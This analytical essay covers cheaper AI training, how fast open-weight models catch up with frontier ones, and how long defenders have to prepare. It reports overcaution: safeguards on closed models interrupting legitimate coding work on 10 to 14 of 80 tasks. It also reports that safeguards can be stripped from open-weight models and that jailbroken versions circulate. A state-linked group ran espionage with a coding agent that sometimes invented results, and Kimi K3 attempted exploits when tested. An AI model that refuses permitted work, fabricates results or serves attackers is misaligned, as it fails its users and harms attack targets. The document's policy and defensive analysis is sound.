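DeepSeek fared much better by 2026. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4-Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. List prices partly explain why the result varies so much by task.

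| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the system has already processed and stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Assume that V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini use the same number of tokens for each task. An agent that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million stored ones and writes 50,000 costs about $0.38 with V4-Pro and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a new 500,000-token document and writing a 5,000-token summary costs about $0.89 with V4-Pro and $0.40 with GPT-5.4 mini.

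The savings were far greater compared with larger American models. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the average cost at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. It also estimated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at July prices. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, the price if all of them were cached input. DeepSeek must have lowered its prices between May and July, long after it had paid to train the model.

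## Who gains when training gets cheaper

Large developers also gain when training gets cheaper. They can use the same chips and algorithms as small developers, and they have far more money to spend on them. Small developers may therefore not gain the most, despite results like that of Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on a fraction of the compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

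Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Both follow from one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

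Hardware price-performance (f_h) determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency (f_a) determines how much performance those operations yield. If an improvement in either lets a small developer reach last year's standard, it therefore also lets a large developer exceed this year's.

The access effect is easy to see in past prices. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, which would be a fall of about threefold a year.

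Pilz and colleagues divide developers into three groups to work out who benefits. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors can afford substantial training runs but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects.

Suppose a new capability would cost $2 billion to reach today and that the cost falls fourfold each year. A large investor with $1 billion could afford it in six months, a secondary actor with $10 million in almost four years, and an individual with $10,000 in almost nine. By the time the secondary actor reaches it, the large investor can afford a hundred times as much training as the capability requires and has probably found several newer ones.

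Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. They add that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability without rigorous testing. Their conclusion about the largest spenders applies mainly to general-purpose models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost around $160 at V3's cost per operation. A specialised biological model with dangerous uses could therefore come from a small laboratory first.

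### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

The delay follows from two numbers. Suppose a follower spends r times less than the leader did, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the follower's money goes gᵗ times as far as the leader's did. It catches up with the leader's old model when gᵗ equals r, so

t = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies this formula to four of the published estimates of algorithmic progress. The last column shows how much smaller a follower's budget could be if the formula were right, working backwards from the four-month average lag of open-weight models.

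| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth | Budget ratio that fits a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.4 |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 3.9 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of r, so a developer with a budget 100 times smaller waits only twice as long as one with a budget 10 times smaller. Small developers are therefore closer behind in time than their budgets suggest. The estimates of g leave out cheaper hardware, which adds a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. Including it would cut the wait at the top of the second column from 2.1 years to 1.6, and the wait at 16-fold progress from about ten months to nine.

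Even so, the formula doesn't fit the measured lag well. A four-month lag implies that followers spend at least a quarter of what leaders do, but the estimated gaps in training compute are much larger than fourfold.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic theory that every developer's budget stays constant, that all developers have the same methods and pay the same hardware prices, and that each can use only the models it trains. They also discuss what happens without these assumptions.

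Training budgets have grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, an increase of nearly threefold a year over GPT-3. If a follower's budget stays the same while the leader's grows, r rises with each new leading model and the follower waits longer. If the follower's budget also grows, by a factor of h each year, the wait falls to ln(r) ÷ ln(g × h). With r at 10 and g at 6, a follower that doubles its spending every year catches up in 11 months instead of 15.

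New methods don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips, which may give them cheaper computing than outsiders can buy. A six-month delay in getting the leader's improvements would add six months to a follower's wait. Techniques that work best at large scale lengthen the wait further for small developers, but followers can shorten it by learning from the leader's successes and failures.

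Dropping the last assumption matters most. Many people who could never train a leading model can pay to use one through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can still set rules and cut them off. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, others get the capability immediately and the developer permanently loses that control. In these cases the catch-up formula doesn't apply, because nobody has to train the model again.

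### Why followers arrive early

CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier, so we can test the formula against it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took 6.8 times as much compute as V4-Pro. With r at 6.8, the formula gives a wait of 21 months if progress is threefold a year, 13 months if it is sixfold and 8 months if it is sixteenfold.

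The 16-fold rate, which fits V4-Pro's eight months, is MIRI's median estimate for catching up, while the sixfold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. The five months between the two predictions could be the time V4-Pro saved by following the frontier, including through any distillation. This is tentative because both rates are very uncertain. If GPT-5 took half as much compute as estimated, sixfold progress alone would explain the eight months.

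Z.ai's short delay looks much harder to explain when r compares spending on all R&D compute. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on it in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. With r at 23, even 60-fold annual progress gives a wait of nine months, but CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind. The true r may be lower, because Z.ai's disclosed figure was incomplete and it has probably raised its spending since then. If a follower can skip most of the leader's research, the size of the final run is also a better guide to its delay than the whole research budget.

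Hidden budgets are a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) cites figures from The Information that put DeepSeek's 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million). OpenAI spent 28 times as much on R&D compute in 2024, so the formula predicts a wait of at least ten months even at 60-fold progress. But DeepSeek's new spending excludes chips that it and its parent company already owned. If SemiAnalysis was right about the 50,000 Hopper chips, renting that many at two dollars an hour each would cost about $880 million a year. Adding this cuts the ratio to about five, and V4-Pro's eight-month wait would then require only about tenfold progress. This probably overstates DeepSeek's research budget, because some of those chips had other uses.

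Public benchmarks can also understate the lag. One comparison with private tests suggested they do so by a factor of two, which would put the true average nearer eight months than four. An eight-month lag is consistent with budgets 2 to 15 times smaller, depending on which of the table's four rates is used, and that range includes the ratios for V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5.

Epoch AI's average also follows whichever open-weight model is best at the time, so a typical follower will be further behind. For a single company, a lag of six to eight months is probably a fairer estimate than four. Catching up that quickly requires fast progress in efficiency, but the published estimates don't rule it out.

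### Whether small budgets converge on the leaders

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leading companies' advantage will matter less and less, because each additional dollar of compute improves a model less than the one before. Even companies whose spending grows exponentially would eventually have models only slightly more capable than their competitors'.

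They compare a leader, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, depends on training compute C in this way:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. At the start, both developers spend $1,000 on a model, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP and leaves their loss 0.85 above that minimum. The leader's advantage in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when it spends 70 times as much as the small developer. After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million on a model, 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but its advantage has shrunk to 0.09.

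The timing of the peak advantage depends on the formula for loss. With an older scaling law, the advantage peaks only after about ten years. The gap in loss eventually closes regardless, because both developers approach the same minimum loss.

Small developers fall further behind the leader in time, even as the difference in loss between their models and the leader's shrinks. In this example, the small developer moves along the curve at only 52 per cent of the leader's speed. After ten years it matches what the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is almost five years behind.

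Pilz and colleagues accept most of this. They also expect diminishing returns, and describe performance ceilings beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on training them would bring almost no benefit. A voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Near such a ceiling, the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up.

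The two papers disagree about whether better performance at the frontier will still be worth having. Pilz and colleagues say that large investors keep their advantage provided they can get more value from better performance. Gundlach and colleagues think that loss captures most of what matters, and loss can't fall below a certain level. Neither paper proves its premise, and each premise may hold for some uses but not others. In stock trading or a court case, for example, a small advantage can be enough to win.

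In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) give up the general claim. They prove that the gap closes on any performance measure that has an upper limit, as long as more compute never makes the result worse. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute, the leader's advantage grows forever.

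The same AI models can fall on both sides of this line. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the task horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and compare the leader with a developer whose spending stays at the level of GPT-4. Their published constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's task horizon | Fixed-budget developer's task horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on one-hour tasks |
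|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | nearly 100% | 99% |

These figures are stylised and aren't forecasts. They show why a customer with one-hour tasks would eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, while a customer with a year-long project would still have reason to. The two measures behave differently because small errors add up over a long task. By the paper's estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute. Once errors are rare, halving them makes little difference to a short task, but it doubles the number of steps the model can string together before it is more likely than not to fail.

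Existing data can't settle the dispute. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But these are the prices customers pay, and a developer can sell a model cheaply after spending heavily to train it. The test also has a maximum score, so both sides would expect the gap to narrow as the leading models approach it. When the researchers used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

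Their argument is also weaker for today's training methods. They assume all models are converging on the same fixed target, the patterns in human text. Developers can aim beyond human text with reinforcement learning or training data written by other models, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds in those cases.

The disagreement matters less for dangerous capabilities where most of the harm becomes possible once a model reaches a certain level, such as being able to guide a novice through a key step towards a weapon. Both views imply that small developers will eventually reach that level. The two sides differ on whether the leading developers will by then have much more powerful models, which could be used for attack or defence.

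### DeepSeek's growing budget

DeepSeek became famous for needing little money, and for years it refused outside investment. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed 20 billion yuan of this (The Business Times, *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation*). In October it reportedly raised about $15 billion more, twice its original target (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, citing unnamed sources). Company records later put the second round at 105.5 billion yuan (World Journal, *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*).

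DeepSeek's spending had already risen. According to figures 黄 relays, it spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. Annualized, that is about sixteen times its 2025 spending.

This is what we would expect if Pilz and colleagues are right. When the leaders' budgets grow, a developer trying to stay close behind them has to spend more too, however efficient it is. The Business Times likewise concludes that the rising cost of staying at the frontier forced DeepSeek to change its strategy. If developers with small budgets were already catching up with the leaders in the ways DeepSeek cares about, DeepSeek could have saved the money and waited.

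Another explanation is that DeepSeek needs the hardware to serve its customers. Its revenue in those seven months was only 475 million yuan, but that was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The company is also planning a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Such a centre could both train and run models. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) lists model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as purposes of the October round but gives no breakdown. The fundraising shows that DeepSeek expects to need far more computing, but only part of that may be for staying near the frontier.

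The leaders are raising money faster still. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $22 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised more than $100 billion by October. If training budgets were proportional to funds raised, r would be at least 4.5, and the wait at 16-fold progress would be about six and a half months. In November, weeks after DeepSeek's record-breaking round had narrowed the gap, Anthropic's stock market listing raised another $119.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. If all of that went to the company, its total would be about ten times DeepSeek's, and the wait would grow to ten months.

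Lee Kai-fu, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, roughly estimated that DeepSeek's models may trail American rivals by about 10 per cent in capability at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. The estimate is hard to check without knowing which cost he meant or how he measured capability. A user with short, routine tasks would save money and lose little from such a gap, but the cheaper model might never finish a month-long project.

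Investors seem to think the last 10 per cent is valuable. They valued Anthropic at $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, about twenty times DeepSeek's valuation in its October funding round. But better models may not be the only reason for the difference in valuation. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early leader can keep its customers by building its models into products that are inconvenient to leave, even after competitors catch up in performance. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so other companies can sell access to its models and keep the revenue.

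## How capabilities reach everyone and how long defenders have

When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone, including people who want to do harm, can use the model without having to train one. Someone who wants a dangerous capability, such as help breaking into computer networks, can train a model that has it, modify an open-weight model, or run a model somebody else trained. Cheaper training directly lowers the cost of only the first option, and small groups are the least likely to choose it.

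### Training, modifying and running a model

| Route | Money | Skill | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a near-frontier model | About $16 million for V4-Pro's pre-training, and several times that with the research behind it | A team of experienced researchers and engineers | Thousands of chips for weeks (V3 used 2,048 for 57 days) |
| Modifying an open-weight model | Very little for a small change, about $82,000 for a training stage like R1's last | A few people who know machine learning | Enough chips to hold the model, and usually more than running it takes |
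| Running a finished model | $3 to $15 per million tokens for Kimi K3, or the rent of the chips | Almost none through a hosting company, some engineering otherwise | Anything from a laptop to a rack of data-centre chips |

People modify open-weight models to add abilities or to remove safeguards. Adding an ability takes suitable training data and a base model strong enough to learn from it. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes very little computing power. Many users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because versions with weakened refusals already circulate in underground communities, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*.

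Running a model takes the least skill, and the model need not be open-weight. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. However, it got into only a few of the targets and sometimes invented results. The attackers had not trained a model, and Anthropic could detect the campaign because they used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have had a record of it.

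### Whether cheap training arms small groups

A few million dollars is a modest sum for a company, but most small groups don't have it. A group with $100,000 can download V4-Pro today for free, but its budget is 160 times too small to train an equivalent model. By the catch-up formula, it would have to wait 1.8 years to do so if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, or 4.6 years if it improves threefold. Both figures assume the group can match DeepSeek's engineering, get the chips and avoid failed runs.

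Specialised biological models are an exception. Some cost so little to train that money was never much of a barrier, and data and expertise matter more.

For general-purpose models, cheap training spreads capabilities mainly by increasing the number of developers who can afford to build a strong model and then publish its weights. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent with two developers, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. Real companies don't decide independently, since they copy each other's strategies and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. Still, one release is enough to reach everybody. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for this reason that controlling how capabilities spread becomes less feasible as the number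 of advanced developers grows.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights by 27 July. During those eleven days it could monitor accounts and cut off users, but once the weights were public it could do so only for customers of its own service.

The change mattered less for cyber misuse than it might have, because K3's safeguards had already failed to prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks when UK AISI / CAISI tested it before the weights came out.

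K3's size limits who can run it. According to Moonshot's model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them to process each token. Most of the parameters take up four bits each, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion need at least 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). For reasonable speed, nearly all of this has to stay in the chips' own memory, since the model may use any of its 896 experts for the next token.

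The setup guide for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight comparable ones from AMD. Eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips have too little memory, 1.13 terabytes in total, so a user who described their setup on Hugging Face used sixteen. Their system produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests.

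At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, those sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. At 147 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost $91, six times what Moonshot charges for output. The user found that total speed was still rising with the number of requests, so a busier system would cost less per token. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient operation, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

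A home computer could in principle keep the weights on its disk and read only the parts it needs, but this would be very slow. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at half a byte each, and a fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need over seven seconds to read them. A 10,000-token answer would take about 20 hours. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would speed this up, but not enough for an attack that runs to millions of tokens.

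A criminal organisation could afford $35,000 a month, but most people would go to a hosting company. Willison noted that on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own prices. The licence gives Moonshot some influence over large hosting businesses by requiring them to reach a separate agreement with it. Hosts can also keep logs and block customers. But a blocked customer can try another host, and someone who rents the chips directly doesn't need a host.

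### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

K3 won't fit on a laptop, but a later, smaller model may match it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, less than eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. GPT-5 scored 69 a week after the Qwen model. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

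More recent results suggest that small models have kept improving quickly. The best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in the two years to May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. The post's figure of a doubling every 10.7 months means little, because nobody has shown that a score of 40 represents twice the ability of a score of 20. People usually compress a model to fit it on a laptop, which can make it perform worse than its published score.

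Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, tested whether laptop-sized models could reliably work as coding agents. Three models from four months earlier failed every attempt. Two new ones, from Google and Alibaba, succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, about as often as the much larger models tested. This was one person's small test, and the large models scored close to full marks, so it is weak evidence about long or difficult tasks. But it shows how suddenly small models can become usable.

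If Epoch AI's range still holds, a model running on a good gaming computer could match the July 2026 frontier on benchmarks sometime between January and July 2027. Nobody could monitor or withdraw such a model.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), notes that the best model is getting more expensive to build while matching an older one is getting cheaper. A policy can therefore try to track whoever is at the frontier, who will need enormous computing clusters for some time. Or it can try to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, away from everyone who might abuse it. Toner thinks the second kind of policy has to become more invasive and less effective every year.

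She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls have worked at least in part because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that even so they have required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

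Toner proposes using the delay instead. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer: a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In the simplest form,

buffer = date the capability is widely available − date defenders can clearly foresee it

Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a time. Evaluators can also lengthen it by making the danger clear sooner. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

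How long defenders have also depends on what counts as widely available. If an open-weight release counts, the measured lag on cyber tasks gives them four to seven months from the capability's first appearance. If the model must run on one gaming chip, they have perhaps six to twelve months.

### Whether efficiency shortens the buffer

Greater training efficiency may leave defenders less time to prepare for a new capability. The argument is that followers would match the capability sooner, one of them would publish its model's weights, and attackers would then start using the capability.

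The argument about timing is right for capabilities that already exist but less clearly right for future ones. Suppose efficiency normally improves sixfold a year, and someone finds an extra threefold saving that every developer adopts. Followers will match today's models about seven months sooner (ln 3 ÷ ln 6 = 0.61 years). But the leader will also reach its next capability about seven months sooner, so the gap between leader and follower stays the same. Defenders still lose some time if they had foreseen that capability and were already preparing for it. A saving that helps only followers, such as distillation, is worse for defenders because it narrows the gap.

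Training became far cheaper between 2023 and 2026, but open-weight models' average lag behind the frontier rose slightly in general capability, from three months to four, and fell on cyber tasks. These measurements don't show conclusively whether cheaper training shortens the lag.

Developers can choose whether to publish their models, however little training costs. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, although it has published many other models. A developer could also wait some months, rather than eleven days, after opening its service before publishing the weights, and Toner favours that kind of delay. But only one capable developer has to publish for the capabilities to reach everyone, and so far several have.

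Attackers can't always use a capability as soon as they have the model. K3 could take over a simulated company network, but only when the testers had given it a way in and the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". A biological attack would also require materials and laboratory skill. These obstacles give defenders some time after a model is released.

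Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If those models' weights are already public, defenders get no warning period.

### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic tried to use the buffer with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company said that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. It restricted the release to defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI has also staged access to its models' cyber abilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit access to GPT-6 Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers.

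A restricted release gives defenders time only until another developer publishes a model with the same ability. Anthropic's researchers first saw a model build complete exploits unaided in April 2026, when they tested Mythos Preview. By September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also do this. Defenders therefore had about five months, or a little more if GLM-5.3 is less capable than Mythos Preview.

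It is harder to know how well defenders used that time. The number of flaws a model finds is a poor measure, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may now be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a program and its maintainers can fix 100 a month, 500 will remain after five months. If a public model that finds the same flaws were released then, attackers could use it to find those 500. Extra engineers would have helped the maintainers more than a sixth month before the release.

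Restricting access also leaves some defenders out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice. Lawfare criticised government approval of releases as arbitrary, with unknown standards and contested legal authority. It added that controls on release do not address the risks of models that companies use internally.

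### How long defences take

Software companies can often write an urgent fix in days, and a browser that updates itself may install it soon afterwards. Other systems take much longer to update. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but two months later the attack still spread to more than 200,000 computers. Hospitals and factories often can't switch off a machine to update it, and some equipment no longer gets updates.

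A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well models turn known flaws into working exploits. As open-weight models get better at this, organisations will have less time to install each fix, however long the buffer is for the capability as a whole.

A lag of four to seven months is therefore long enough to repair the most important flaws in well-maintained software, but probably too short to change how a country's power and water companies run their computers, which Toner thinks could be extremely difficult.

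Biological defences mostly take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. Eleven months was exceptionally fast, and it followed many years of research on similar viruses and on the vaccine technology. Developers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without finishing one. Some other measures on Toner's list, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, could be ready sooner. The lags above come from cyber tests and general benchmarks, so they are only a loose guide to how long defenders have in biology.

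These times make early forecasts especially valuable. A government gains more by starting work on vaccines a year before a model can help make a virus than by delaying the model's release by a month or two.

### Whether open models favour attack or defence

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, attackers have an advantage because they need only one vulnerable computer. If each of a company's 500 computers has a 99 per cent chance of being correctly updated, the chance that at least one is still vulnerable is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. An automated attacker can try all of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that a model's full attempt at a simulated company attack cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Defenders, as Zhang and colleagues point out, pay for security tools, monitoring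 and training whether or not anyone attacks.

Defenders have advantages too. Breaking into one vulnerable computer doesn't have to give an attacker access to the whole network. The same British agency also found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates. AI has let attackers exploit these on a larger scale, but Woodward and Rogoyski don't think it yet gets them into systems with sound basic security.

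Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems or watch for attacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond when something departs from it. A defender with access to a frontier model would have a better tool than an attacker limited to open-weight models. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but someone still has to build the model into software that hospitals and small companies use.

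Open-weight models are useful for defence because nobody can withdraw them and defenders can run them on confidential data without sending it to another company. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Decoder. Safeguards on closed models can also interrupt legitimate work. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, safeguards interrupted Claude Fable 5 on 14 of 80 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 10. Moonshot sells a competing model and chose the tasks, but defenders do have to write and test code that looks like an attack.

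Gomes makes a broader case for openness. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud regions that offer GPUs, so open weights may be their best chance of having AI they control. If developers or their governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects some users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial copies, where oversight is weakest.

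This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models, but a weaker one for publishing every model immediately. An attacker can use new weights the day they are released, while a hospital may need months to buy, test and install a defence built on them. Delaying publication therefore helps the hospital if it can get supervised access in the meantime, or if someone else uses the time to repair the software it depends on.

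## Whether cheaper competition shortens safety testing

A developer that delays a release gives outsiders time to prepare and gives itself time to test. If it expects a cheap rival to match its model within months, it may not want to wait. The fear that low-cost training shortens safety testing depends on four claims:

1. Cheaper training brings rivals closer to the leading developers.
2. The leaders notice and feel pressed to release sooner.
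3. Under that pressure, they shorten the testing window.
4. In a shorter window, testers miss dangers they would otherwise have found.

The argument fails if any of these is false, although developers could still be cutting their testing for other reasons.

### How much closer rivals have come

The measured lags only partly support the first claim, because open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier on cyber tasks but not in general capability. A more efficient method doesn't by itself close the gap if every developer adopts it.

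Cheaper training lets more companies compete. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each published models in 2026 that were, by outside estimates, within about eight months of the frontier. Having more rivals could affect a leading company differently from having a smaller lead over the nearest one, and theorists have modelled both.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", is how much the team minds losing.

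Suppose first that the teams know only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, three choose 0.33 and five choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five.

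The size of the lead matters when teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would take that risk because losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, so that the second team would have to give up all precautions to catch up. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. If a cheap follower cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, with enmity still at 1, the leader's safety also falls to 0.1.

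When each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can make disaster less likely, because the weak teams take most of the risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formulas give a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

The cost of training doesn't appear in this model, so cheaper training can enter only as more teams or a smaller lead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a price for compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and a more capable system may be harder to make safe. If cheaper compute leads a developer to buy c times as much for both purposes, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

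c^(α − θβ)

Here α and β describe how well safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer doubles its compute, the odds improve by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5. When all developers are alike, cheaper compute therefore reduces safety only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. This is hard to check because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, researchers have studied how safety scales with compute far less than how performance does.

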